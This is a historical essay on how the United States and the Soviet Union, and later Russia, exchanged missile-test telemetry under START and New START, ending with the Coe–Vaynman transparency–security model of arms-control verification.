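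Other parts of the package made the test data more valuable. The two sides were negotiating a cap on total throw-weight, which the Americans offered to set at 54 percent of the Soviet total. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the totals declared for September 1990 as 6,626 tonnes for the Soviet Union and 2,361 for the United States. The eventual limit of 3,600 tonnes therefore required a large cut only from the Soviet Union.

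The Americans also proposed a way to count the warheads on future types of missile. The count would be the largest number of releases, real or simulated, in any test. To stop a state from testing with a few warheads and later adding more, the count could not fall below 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest reentry vehicle. For a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 200 kilograms, the minimum would be 1,600 divided by 200, or eight warheads, even if the missile had released only six in tests. The monitoring side would therefore have needed evidence of weight as well as a count of releases.

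The Soviet side suggested reusing SALT II's definition of a new type of missile, with its five percent margins. American negotiators had instructions to reject the definition's throw-weight test because the test would cause "ambiguities and compliance concerns similar to those in SALT II". After the dispute over the SS-25, American officials preferred a definition that did not depend on comparing two uncertain estimates of throw-weight.

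A single flight could bear on how many warheads a missile was counted as carrying. In 1987 the two governments had credited the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, with seven warheads, but in the data exchanged in 1990 the Soviet Union declared only three. In August 1990 the Soviet Union flew an SS-N-18 with more than three reentry vehicles. Shevardnadze wrote to Baker that this launch had helped to use up the old seven-warhead front ends. He said the missiles still in service had a new design that could not hold more than three, and that American inspectors would be able to confirm this.

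### Settling the treaty in 1991

Talks on telemetry continued until the last month of the negotiations. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* records that Linton Brooks of the American delegation asked his Soviet counterpart, Yuri Nazarkin, whether some parts of the ban on data denial could start before the treaty entered into force. By then their superiors were taking over the negotiations. According to the interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers memoirs, Bush wrote to Gorbachev in July and disclosed the American "bottom line" on each major issue still open, to the dismay of the American team in Geneva. Gorbachev then sent his new foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, to meet Baker.

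On 29 July 1991, the day negotiations finished and two days before Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty, both sides promised to stop all encryption and jamming in missile tests from 120 days after signature. The promise would last for one year or until START entered into force, whichever came first. The American commentary describes it as a voluntary act outside the treaty. Unless the two governments renewed it, the promise expired in late November 1992, two years before the treaty's own ban took effect.

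### From launch to delivery

START's telemetry rules are in Article X of the treaty and in a separate protocol. Article X required each side to take measurements on board during every test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile, and to broadcast all those measurements. A state therefore could not fly a missile without a transmitter and claim that it had no telemetry to share. But each side still chose what to measure, so if its engineers stopped measuring fuel flow, for instance, it had no fuel-flow data to hand over.

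The article also banned practices that would stop the other side from receiving the signal. SALT II had named only encryption, and only as an example. START also banned jamming, which creates interference on the broadcast frequencies, and encapsulation, with a few exceptions. It prohibited beaming the signal so narrowly that only a few places could receive it, and the two sides explained in a joint statement that missiles should transmit almost equally in all directions. If an antenna pointed only at the testing side's own ships, the other side could not use the broadcast even if it was unencrypted.

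The protocol set no minimum signal power and did not require the testing side to keep its current practices. A weak signal could therefore still be hard for the NRO to pick up, although the monitoring side would eventually receive a recording of it.

FAS's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which includes later amendments, required the testing side to give the monitoring side tapes of everything the missile had broadcast and of any encapsulated data that the testing side had recovered. The tapes were originally due within 50 days of the flight, but the two sides later extended this to 65. Each tape came with a summary giving the type of missile, the date, the recording speed, and the radio frequency and other details of each track. The testing side also had to mark any gaps or poor-quality stretches and explain them if it could.

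The monitoring side might receive a merged recording instead of the original tapes. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another American government commentary, explains that several ground stations might record the same signal, and that the testing side could merge their recordings into one if it kept all the information. Merging made the exchange more convenient and avoided showing exactly what each station had received.

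If a tape was incomplete or too poor to process, the monitoring side had 45 days to complain. The testing side then had 30 days to send new copies or explain the fault. Under the amended deadline, an answer might arrive 140 days after the flight. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the monitoring side could go to START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Like the old Standing Consultative Commission, this was a forum for the governments to settle matters between themselves. But the monitoring side could now point to a breach of a specific duty, such as a missing tape or ten unreadable seconds, without having to prove that it had impeded verification.

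### Explaining the tapes

A tape is of limited use to someone who does not know how its data are arranged. START required the testing side to supply with the tapes a detailed description of the format and part of the lists of channels and conversion factors that Brandwein's analysts had lacked.

Telemetry systems usually group bits into words and words into frames, and repeat the frame many times a second. For example, a hypothetical missile that sends 50 frames a second, each with 100 ten-bit words, transmits 50,000 bits a second. The testing side had to describe its format, so analysts no longer had to reconstruct it from the signal. The description had to give the real missile's equivalents of these numbers and explain how to find the start of each frame, where each item of data was, the order of its bits, and how the equipment represented negative numbers. It also had to cover any compression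 or error-correcting codes.

The other side could locate an item without knowing what it measured. The testing side had to name items and give conversion factors only for those needed to establish three things: the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism, when they separated, and the times of the commands and releases for the reentry vehicles. In the invented example, the testing side might explain that word 37 recorded acceleration and that a value of 500 meant 50 m/s². Word 38 might record fuel flow, but the testing side could call it "item 38" and leave out the units.

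This was less than the Americans had sought. In their December 1990 paper, they had asked for enough information to convert all the telemetry on the tapes into engineering units, except the data from reentry vehicles. The final list was close to the short one that Scowcroft's colleagues thought no state should ever withhold. The exception for embarrassing failures also disappeared. A state now had fewer channels to explain, so it had less need for permission to hide a fault, although the tape would still contain the record of a failed engine.

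Analysts could still try to identify the unnamed channels by Brandwein's methods. This would have been much easier than in 1964, because they now had complete recordings, a known format and a calibrated acceleration trace to compare with the others. The testing side therefore exposed more than the three kinds of information it had to explain. Under this compromise, engineers did not have to label the details of their engines but could not encrypt them.

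### The acceleration profile

The testing side also had to do part of the analysis. Along with the tapes, it handed over an acceleration profile of the missile's stages and its dispensing mechanism. The profile had at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 m/s².

The acceleration profile had to give the missile's acceleration in three directions, relative to axes that did not turn with the missile. An accelerometer bolted to a missile turns with it, so the raw readings alone do not show which way the missile is accelerating. The testing side had to use every relevant measurement, including those from equipment on the ground. If it could not achieve the required precision, it had to get as close as it could. According to the American commentary, it would have to provide a profile based on engineering estimates even for a flight with no suitable measurements.

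In the earlier invented example, a missile that accelerates at 50 m/s² just before its engine stops weighs 10,000 kilograms. If the acceleration was really 50.1 m/s², the missile weighed about 9,980 kilograms. An error of 0.1 m/s² therefore changes the calculated weight by about 20 kilograms, or half a percent of the 4,000-kilogram throw-weight.

This assumes that the analysts know the thrust exactly. The testing side did not have to label the channels that would reveal the thrust, and the two percent error in thrust considered earlier would affect the calculated weight ten times as much as the error in acceleration. So the profile was far more precise than the weight analysts could calculate from it alone.

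They could avoid the problem if they knew what the missile weighed at some earlier point. In Brandwein's illustration, the mass left at shutdown was 40 percent of the propellant burned. If the stage and its load weighed 14,000 kilograms at ignition, then 10,000 kilograms of propellant had burned and 4,000 kilograms of mass remained. Other evidence from START might supply that starting weight. Each side declared technical data about its missiles and exhibited the missiles for inspection, and the Defense Department lists a later agreement on procedures for weighing them.

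Counting releases was difficult for a different reason. In the earlier example, the first release raises the acceleration by only 0.06 m/s², less than the error the protocol allowed in a single reading. But if the thrusters fired steadily for ten seconds, the profile would contain 50 readings. If the errors were random, averaging the readings would reduce an error of 0.1 m/s² to about 0.014 m/s², small enough to reveal the increase. A constant error would matter even less, because it would affect the readings before and after the release equally.

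However, thrusters may fire in short bursts, which would leave fewer readings to average. Analysts could also find each step using the release times in the interpretive data, and they could look for rehearsed releases.

Agreement Number 11 of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, signed in April 1993, required the profile to continue for at least ten seconds after the last procedure for dispensing a reentry vehicle. The extra time would help analysts see whether the dispensing mechanism went on to another manoeuvre. The testing side could stop earlier if the mechanism no longer responded to control signals, but it had to state that reason.

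### Checking a tape against the broadcast

A state that supplies the evidence of its own compliance may alter that evidence. START's negotiators reduced this risk by requiring the testing side to send much of the evidence twice. The missile broadcast its measurements during the flight, when the monitoring side could record them. Weeks later, the testing side handed over a tape of the same broadcast, which the monitoring side could compare with its own recording.

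Suppose an American ship or satellite recorded a Soviet missile's telemetry from 150 to 290 seconds after launch. When the Soviet tape arrived, analysts could line up the two recordings by their time signals and compare them. They would expect some differences, because a distant receiver picks up noise and loses bits. But if the tape showed lower acceleration than the intercepted signal did for several seconds, and that signal was clear, they would have reason to suspect that someone had changed the tape.

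The Americans could check only the parts of the tape that they had also intercepted, but a forger would not know for certain which parts those were, so changing any of it carried some risk of discovery. The risk was greater if the monitoring side had better receivers and the testing side knew less about them. This gave the NRO a reason to care about signal strength even though the United States was entitled to a tape under the treaty.

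The comparison could not expose a false measurement broadcast by the missile itself, because the tape would contain the same error. To cheat this way, a state would have to corrupt its own engineers' data or give them a secret way to correct it. It would also have to make the false readings agree with one another. The monitoring side could check the reported acceleration against a radar track, which did not depend on Soviet instruments.

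Plasma blocks a reentry vehicle's signal during reentry, so START allowed the testing side to record the measurements from this phase on board and recover them later. A side that did this had to broadcast, when possible, the measurements from before and after the blackout, and had to transmit some of the blackout measurements again once the plasma had cleared. According to the American commentary, these broadcasts helped the monitoring side verify that the tapes were authentic.

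The treaty did not require the final broadcast from a reentry vehicle that was still surrounded by plasma when it hit the surface, because the vehicle could not transmit. The testing side also did not have to install a transmitter solely for this broadcast. These exceptions left the monitoring side with less data to compare, but the missing data concerned reentry, after the missile's stages had burned out and the dispensing mechanism had finished operating.

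### What stayed protected

The testing side did not have to provide interpretive data for telemetry that a reentry vehicle broadcast, so the monitoring side received a recording of the signal but no guide to its format, names or units. It would have to work out what the data meant on its own, as American analysts had always done with Soviet telemetry. This exemption protected information about how the reentry vehicle withstood heat and behaved in the atmosphere.

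Article X closed the loophole that Scowcroft had identified. It prohibited a reentry vehicle from broadcasting data about the functioning of the missile's stages or its dispensing mechanism. Without this rule, an engineer could send fuel-flow readings through the reentry vehicle's transmitter, in a signal that the testing side did not have to explain and could sometimes encrypt. The rule restricted data by its source, so it applied even if the monitoring side could not read the format and recognise a fuel-flow reading. But this would also make it hard to enforce. The monitoring side might notice that the missile's own broadcast had fewer channels than before, or that the reentry vehicle's had unusually many, but it could not easily prove what the extra channels contained.

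START also allowed a small amount of encryption. Each side could choose one existing type of missile and encrypt some of the telemetry from up to two of its tests a year. It had to announce its choice at least 30 days before the first such test and keep it until it retired that type, so it could not switch the exemption to whichever missile it most wanted to conceal. Each side could also encrypt telemetry from types that had already left service. These might still fly in tests of new equipment, but they were no longer part of the arsenal that the treaty limited.

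Even then, the testing side could encrypt only telemetry from the missile's front section, including the reentry vehicles, and only after that section had separated from the dispensing mechanism or the last stage. It could never encrypt telemetry about how the stages or the dispensing mechanism worked. SALT II had left the testing side to judge what it could encrypt. START specified which part of the missile encrypted telemetry could come from and when in the flight encryption could begin, so an observer could check the timing without reading the encrypted measurements.

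Each side could encapsulate or encrypt telemetry on up to 11 flights a year. A flight that used both methods counted as two of the 11. No more than four of the flights could involve any one missile type that had ever flown with a dispensing mechanism.

START normally limited encapsulation to the plasma phase. But the American Minuteman II was designed to record the reentry vehicle's measurements throughout the flight, and American officials thought changing such an old missile would be difficult and expensive, so the treaty allowed the United States to continue.

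The two sides kept the exchange confidential. The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* contains a rule barring the receiving side from publishing the tapes or the accompanying data unless the parties agreed. A government could still release information about its own missiles. Officials who needed the data for treaty work could use them. These officials presumably included the intelligence analysts best able to learn more from the data than the treaty required. The rule kept other countries and the public from seeing the data, but the rival's analysts would still know whatever they had learned from them.

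### Exchanging the machines

American and Russian machines recorded data differently, so each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment and let the other acquire the equipment. The Americans held their demonstration in Washington on 17 August 1992, and the Russians held theirs in Moscow in late January 1993. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia had taken over most of its part in the exchange.

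The protocol originally required each side only to make the machines available, but the parties later agreed to supply an initial set at their own expense. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* lists the contents of both sets. Russia provided demodulators, power supplies, cables and several tape recorders, including recorders for two systems called RTS-9 and BRS-4LR. The United States provided a tape recorder and a device for reading the time code, and added a telemetry receiver and other equipment for decoding signals as a gesture of goodwill. Its list also included a Panasonic video recorder and a colour monitor.

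START set detailed rules for delivering the tape recorders. A state could send up to 17 people to install its equipment, plus an aircrew of up to 15. The other state could object to anyone on the list of visitors and examine the tools they brought. The visitors had to make sure the equipment worked, then sign a report with their hosts. They supplied the technical manuals but did not have to translate them. The receiving state paid for later training and spare parts, and could not pass the equipment or manuals to outsiders.

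The NSA had spent decades reconstructing Soviet signals. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit* reports that while START was in force, from 1994 to 2009, the agency used three large Russian-supplied units to process magnetic tapes from Russian tests. One unit, for submarine missiles, was designed for use on a ship. The Soviet-designed units came with Russian documents, many spare parts and training for the American operators.

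*Salutary Effect of Openness*, a recollection from the Soviet side of the negotiations published by the Luxembourg Forum, says that the treaty's monitoring system "still staggers the imagination". It lists about a hundred kinds of notification, dozens of types of inspection, and the exchange of telemetry after each missile launch, together with the data needed to read it. The American commentary counts only twelve types of inspection, so the recollection may be using a broader category. In both accounts, the telemetry exchange was one part of a large body of evidence that the two sides had lacked under SALT II.

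The parties kept adjusting the telemetry exchange. The Defense Department's list of the commission's agreements runs to number 55, and eight of the titles concern telemetry. One agreement extended the deadline for tapes and data from 50 days to 65. Another changed the summaries so that the testing side no longer had to describe the format of encrypted tracks. Others dealt with maintenance, spare parts and playback machines that the two sides first demonstrated after the treaty entered into force. It is unclear from the titles how many of these agreements began as complaints, but the governments could amend the technical rules without renegotiating the treaty. SALT II's negotiators had never managed to do that for their single sentence on encryption.

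When the exchange ended, the Russian machines were obsolete but still complete. Bernard, the historian of American telemetry intelligence, led the effort to obtain them for the National Cryptologic Museum, which put them on display in its Cold War section in September 2017.

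## Why did New START keep so little of the exchange?

START, which had covered telemetry from nearly every missile test, expired on 5 December 2009 while American and Russian negotiators were still working on its replacement. For the next fourteen months, neither side had to share telemetry or leave it unencrypted. New START revived the exchange when it entered into force in February 2011, but only for at most five launches a year from each side, and in practice the two governments settled on one.

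### The rules of 2010

Under Article IX of New START, the two governments exchanged telemetry by mutual agreement and "on a parity basis". The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, describes the procedure. Early each year, both sides met in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to START's compliance commission, to discuss the previous year's launches. They agreed to share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five each, and the treaty set no minimum. Each side then chose which of its own launches to include.

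The rule on encryption depended on that choice. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, a side considering a launch for the exchange had to announce its broadcast frequencies in advance, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz. It could not encrypt the telemetry it might hand over or otherwise block access to the signal. For every other launch, it could use "any method of denying access".

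The announcement helped the other side record the broadcast and check it against the tape, as under START, but it did not oblige the testing side to hand over the tape. A state could announce many launches and leave them all readable if it wanted a wide choice of which to share later, or announce only one and encrypt the rest if that was the only launch it expected to share.

Under New START, neither side handed over telemetry from reentry vehicles or from other objects that a missile carried into the upper atmosphere or space. START had required recordings of the reentry vehicles' signals, but not a guide to reading them. New START dropped this requirement and let each side encrypt these signals even on a launch whose other telemetry was open.

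The treaty left the Bilateral Consultative Commission to decide how much of each flight a recording had to cover. The governments could have agreed to exchange everything except the exempt signals, but they agreed on less. On 7 February 2012 they signed the commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), on demonstrating playback machines, and a second agreement on the amount of data. Under the second, the recording ran from first-stage ignition to the command that separated the dispensing mechanism from the last stage.

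The recording therefore stopped just before the missile began to release its reentry vehicles. Analysts could still study the acceleration when the last main engine shut down, which reveals most about throw-weight, but they could not use the recording to count releases or spot a rehearsed one. New START also dropped START's ready-made acceleration profile. The separation command was the only item that a side clearly had to identify. For the other readings, the side supplied the format and a designator, which did not have to be a name, so analysts might have to return to Brandwein's methods to find the acceleration channel.

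The data also arrived much later. Under START, a tape was due within 65 days of the flight. Under New START, the two sides had the first 65 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches, and had to deliver the recordings within 60 days of reaching a decision. In October 2015 they extended the discussion period to 120 days. They decided on the 2016 launches on 11 April 2017, so the recording of a missile launched on 1 January 2016 could have arrived as late as 10 June 2017, more than 17 months after the flight.

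### A treaty that did not need telemetry

When the Obama administration announced the treaty, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that the United States did not need telemetry from Russian tests to verify it. According to the Congressional Research Service, telemetry was not needed because New START did not limit throw-weight and did not use test flights to decide how many warheads a missile counted as carrying.

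The second and larger change was in how warheads were counted. Suppose a type of missile has been tested with ten reentry vehicles but is deployed with four. Under a START-style rule that started from the largest number tested, each deployed missile could count as ten warheads, so the monitoring side needed to know what had happened in the tests. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, so each would count as four. A flight test could not establish that number, because it showed how many reentry vehicles a missile was able to carry, not how many were on it in its silo.

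The treaty also let both sides develop new missile types within the overall limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives this as the reason START's extensive sharing was no longer necessary. Russia could declare a new missile and count it toward the limits, with no need for a dispute like the one over the SS-25.

Gates's statement resembles what Moscow had asserted about SALT II in 1978, but it was much easier to defend for New START.

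Telemetry was still valuable as intelligence. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (October 2010) that 15 years of exchanging tapes had given "extraordinary insight" into the design of Russian missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that American intelligence agencies had found the exchange useful, although some sources told the press that newer, mostly classified technology could do the same job. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said the administration had always expected the treaty to include telemetry as a way of building confidence.

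This left the American negotiators in a weak position. They wanted the telemetry data but could not say that the treaty would be unverifiable without it, so Russia could treat the exchange as a favour and limit it.

### Russia's objections

Russia strongly resisted any duty to broadcast and exchange telemetry. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia argued that such a duty would be unequal because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. This American summary may simplify what the Russian delegation said, but the argument is reasonable.

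By 2009, each side had years of tapes from the other's existing missiles, which would stay useful for as long as those missiles stayed in service. Russian analysts would have learned little from another recording of an American missile that had been flying for decades, while American analysts could have gotten their first complete set of engine readings from a recording of a new Russian missile. The Americans would therefore have learned more from an equal exchange of recordings.

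The right to choose which launches to share data from, not the parity rule, solved this problem. Russia could meet its quota with a recording from an old missile and encrypt the tests of its new ones. It would then give away about as much as it received.

The other objection concerned missile defence. The Foreign Relations Committee wrote that neither government wanted to disclose telemetry relating to missile defence systems or to the features that help reentry vehicles penetrate defences. According to the committee, this is why the exchange became "a largely discretionary transparency measure, rather than a verification requirement".

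The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and was building missile defences. Signals from a Russian reentry vehicle or decoy could help American engineers tell real warheads from false ones. The United States was probably concerned about its own defence tests. The exemption for objects carried into the upper atmosphere or space also applied to rockets that reused the first stage of a missile covered by the treaty, which seems to describe some of the targets flown in those tests.

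The two sides began to settle the telemetry dispute in January 2010, when General James Jones, the president's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Moscow. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Americans gave up a general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to exchange telemetry from a small number of tests each year.

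### The case against the compromise

The obvious weakness of the new rules was that Russia could leave all its new missiles out of the exchange of five launches a year, and those were the missiles American analysts most wanted to understand. Russia could also encrypt the new missiles' broadcasts, so the United States would lose signals it might otherwise have intercepted.

When the two sides agreed in February 2012 to share telemetry from only one launch each, The Daily Signal, an outlet founded by the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the American negotiators of giving in to Russia again. It argued that telemetry helps the United States work out how many reentry vehicles a missile could carry, and so how far Russia could expand its deployed arsenal. This concern was serious because a state that deploys a ten-warhead missile with four warheads can add six more in a crisis, and inspectors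 can't detect that capacity by counting the warheads already on the missile.

However, raising the number of launches would have done less to solve this than the criticism implies. Under the agreement on the amount of data, signed the same week, no recording covered the release of warheads. Five recordings would have let analysts estimate throw-weight five times, which limits how many warheads a missile can lift, but would have given no direct evidence of how many its dispensing mechanism could release. The choice of launches and the early cut-off of the recordings probably hurt the United States more than the low number of launches did.

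Some members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee doubted that New START's new verification measures made up for losing nearly all the telemetry and the permanent American monitoring post at the Votkinsk missile factory. The treaty's supporters replied that START had already lapsed, so the alternative was no verification system at all. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the committee that without the treaty the United States would have to guess at Russian forces and might build too many weapons or too few.

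The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. The Senate also required an annual report on how far either side had encrypted telemetry and how useful the exchanges had been.

### Counting warheads directly

The main reply to the critics was that inspectors could now count the reentry vehicles on a missile. They could make up to ten visits a year to bases for deployed missiles or bombers. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles each missile carried, and the inspectors then counted those on one missile of their choice. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. If the hosts said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

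START also let inspectors look at reentry vehicles, but only to confirm that a missile carried no more than the number assigned to its type. New START gave them an exact number to check for each missile.

The committee thought that inspecting ten missiles a year could deter cheating, and a simple calculation shows why. If one missile in ten secretly carries an extra warhead and inspectors choose at random, the chance that a single inspection misses the cheating is 0.9. The chance that ten inspections all miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The inspectors therefore have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one offending missile in the first year and an 88 percent chance after two years. If only one missile in a hundred is overloaded, the chance after two years is about 18 percent, but the violation would be much smaller.

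Real inspections were less random than this, because inspectors could not reach submarines at sea or mobile missiles on patrol, though these had to return eventually. The committee also acknowledged that one discrepancy might prove little. If some missiles of a type carried four warheads and others six, and inspectors found six on a missile declared to have four, the hosts could call it a clerical error. Only several such findings would suggest a pattern.

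Telemetry and these inspections could not replace each other. The inspections checked whether Russia was complying with the treaty's limits, while the critics were asking about its ability to exceed them later. The committee answered the critics with a mostly military argument. The United States planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could hold, so it could add warheads if Russia expanded its force.

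### One launch a year

According to a State Department presentation, the exchange began on 6 April 2012, one day before the deadline. Each side gave the other the recording of one launch from 2011. The exchange excluded launches before the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, including Russia's tests during the fourteen-month gap between treaties.

The playback equipment was more modest than under START. Russia offered a single playback device made in St Petersburg, with its software and manuals. The United States offered a commercial one made in Maryland, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

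The number of launches covered by the exchange never rose. Decisions of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, signed in Geneva between February 2012 and April 2019, provide for exchanging telemetry from one launch by each side for every year from 2011 to 2018, or eight launches each out of a possible forty. The decisions do not name the missiles. The Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed the 2016 decision in a statement reported by TASS (2016) but gave no details.

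The exchange continued after relations broke down over Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Its small size may have helped it last, because each government could choose a launch that revealed little.

The Defense Department's list of decisions ends in April 2019, and it is unclear whether the two sides shared anything from later launches. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, the pandemic kept the commission from meeting in 2020. It met for the last time in October 2021, Defense News (2023) reported.

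### The suspension of 2023

Both sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, to protest American support for Ukraine. On 21 February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. A week later it stopped sending data and notifications, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers.

The American government called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, dated 1 June 2023, said the United States would no longer provide telemetry. It said that the treaty required an exchange on an agreed number of launches, that Russia would not meet to agree on that number, and that the United States had no duty to hand over data unilaterally. It described the US measures as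 reversible if Russia returned to compliance.

The telemetry exchange under New START was easy to stop because it depended on a new agreement every year, and Russia only had to stay away from the meeting. Under START, by contrast, a state that withheld a tape broke a specific duty within weeks of the flight. The State Department treated Russia's absence as a violation. Its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024 found that Russia had failed in its duty to discuss and agree on launches from 2023, and that no exchange had taken place. But the Department could not say that Russia owed a recording of any particular launch. It also could not object to encryption on launches whose telemetry Russia did not plan to share, because the annex had allowed this even when the treaty was working normally.

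The same document supports Gates's view that the treaty could do without telemetry. The State Department said it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during 2024. It was highly confident that there had been no large breach, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. To reduce this uncertainty, it wanted the return of inspections, declarations of warhead numbers and notifications, but did not list telemetry.

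### After the treaty

In September 2025, Russia proposed that it and the United States keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer covered numbers of weapons and would not by itself have restored the telemetry exchange. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

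The telemetry rules ended with the treaty, because the commission's agreements on the amount of data, the playback machines and the timetable each stated that they would remain in force only as long as the treaty did. These treaties no longer require either country to share telemetry from missile tests or to leave it unencrypted. A separate 1988 agreement provides for advance notice of ICBM and submarine missile launches, and both governments said in 2023 that they would continue to follow it. Such notice can help the other side prepare its receivers and radars, but it does not make encrypted signals readable.

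As of December 2026, there is no draft treaty that could restore the exchange, because negotiations have not begun. In August, a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in proposing new initiatives in the present situation. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that a replacement would take lengthy negotiations between experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 16 November, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO had allowed for the possibility of a new treaty including all the nuclear powers.

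Three days later, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but no talks on limits. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result "woefully insufficient" and urged the three countries, with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Verifying such a freeze would depend mainly on counting weapons, as verifying New START did. Telemetry would be needed again only if a new treaty also limited what the missiles could do.

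## Why did the willingness to share test data rise and then fall?

In 1972, Washington and Moscow had no rule on telemetry. They later exchanged recordings of nearly every missile test, but by 2023 they had stopped exchanging any. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general theory that might explain these changes. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

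### Enough to reassure, too little to exploit

In their model, one state might build weapons in secret, and the other could respond with war or an arms race. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on satellites, spies and other means of its own, or it can open itself to monitoring. Opening up includes admitting inspectors, reporting data and not concealing things from the rival's intelligence services. By that definition, a state that leaves its telemetry unencrypted is partly open, even if it never hands over a tape of the data.

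Let *τ* be the chance that the monitoring side detects secret arming in a given period. Greater transparency raises *τ*. An agreement requires *τ* to be at least *L*, the lowest value at which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

In this invented example, which leaves out the model's discount for delay, peace is worth 100 units in total. Without a deal, a conflict leaves the monitoring side with 60 units and its rival with 30, and wastes the other 10. The rival gives up 1 unit to try to arm in secret, with a 10 percent chance of success. Success would raise what it could get in a conflict from 30 units to 70. One attempt is therefore worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 units to the rival.

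To make compliance more attractive, the monitoring side can offer at most the 10 units that peace saves. A cheater loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if it fails and the monitoring side detects it. The chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9*τ*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the expected loss, 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), reaches 3, so *L* is about 0.22. If success brought 60 extra units instead of 40, *L* would double to about 0.44.

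When the monitoring side can reach *L* with its own satellites and receivers, neither side has to open up. Coe and Vaynman put SALT I in this group. Otherwise the monitored side must cooperate, and its rival may learn where it is weak. In the example, the monitored side can always shut the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 33 units. A deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 67 for the monitoring side. If the monitoring side learns enough to get more than 67 from a conflict, it does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The highest safe value of *τ* is therefore the most the monitoring side can learn before this happens, called *H*. An agreement that depends on cooperation is possible only if *L* is no higher than *H*.

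Without this second limit, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored side could keep revealing more until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

*H* is low when information about what the treaty limits is hard to separate from other secrets. Missile telemetry is an extreme case because one broadcast can carry both the acceleration that reveals throw-weight and readings about accuracy. Negotiators can sometimes separate the two kinds of information. For the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, American technicians built a scanner for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by the dimensions of the second stage, without revealing the SS-25's other details, as Coe and Vaynman describe in the appendix to their article. START's telemetry rules similarly required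 the testing side to label acceleration, separations and releases, but not the rest. Even the scanner's narrow measurement led to a dispute. The Soviet Union refused to let it image missiles for ten days in March 1990, until the Americans changed their procedures, according to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

### Objections to the model

In the model, *L* follows from the temptation to cheat, but Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of nuclear verification, sees the standard of proof as a political settlement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on her history and gives the example of the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

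American verification standards also changed between treaties. Hafemeister notes that when Baker presented START to the Senate in 1992, he kept the old requirement to detect militarily significant violations in time and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. The added requirement raised *L* for reasons that had little to do with missiles or sensors.

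Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes are hard to settle only because opening up to monitoring is dangerous. If it were harmless, a government could accept as much monitoring as its most suspicious critics wanted. Their argument works if the critics really want information, but Barry Goldwater found SALT II adequately verifiable and still planned to vote against it.

Another objection is that governments use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely, as Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it with fewer resources, and in their model how the gains are divided does not affect whether a deal is possible. But that division may affect which data a government asks for. START's telemetry exchange helped the United States check a throw-weight limit that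 required a large cut only from the Soviet Union.

The reasoning can also be circular if we infer that the trade-off was mild from the fact that two states reached an agreement. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by using what officials said at the time, which works better for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

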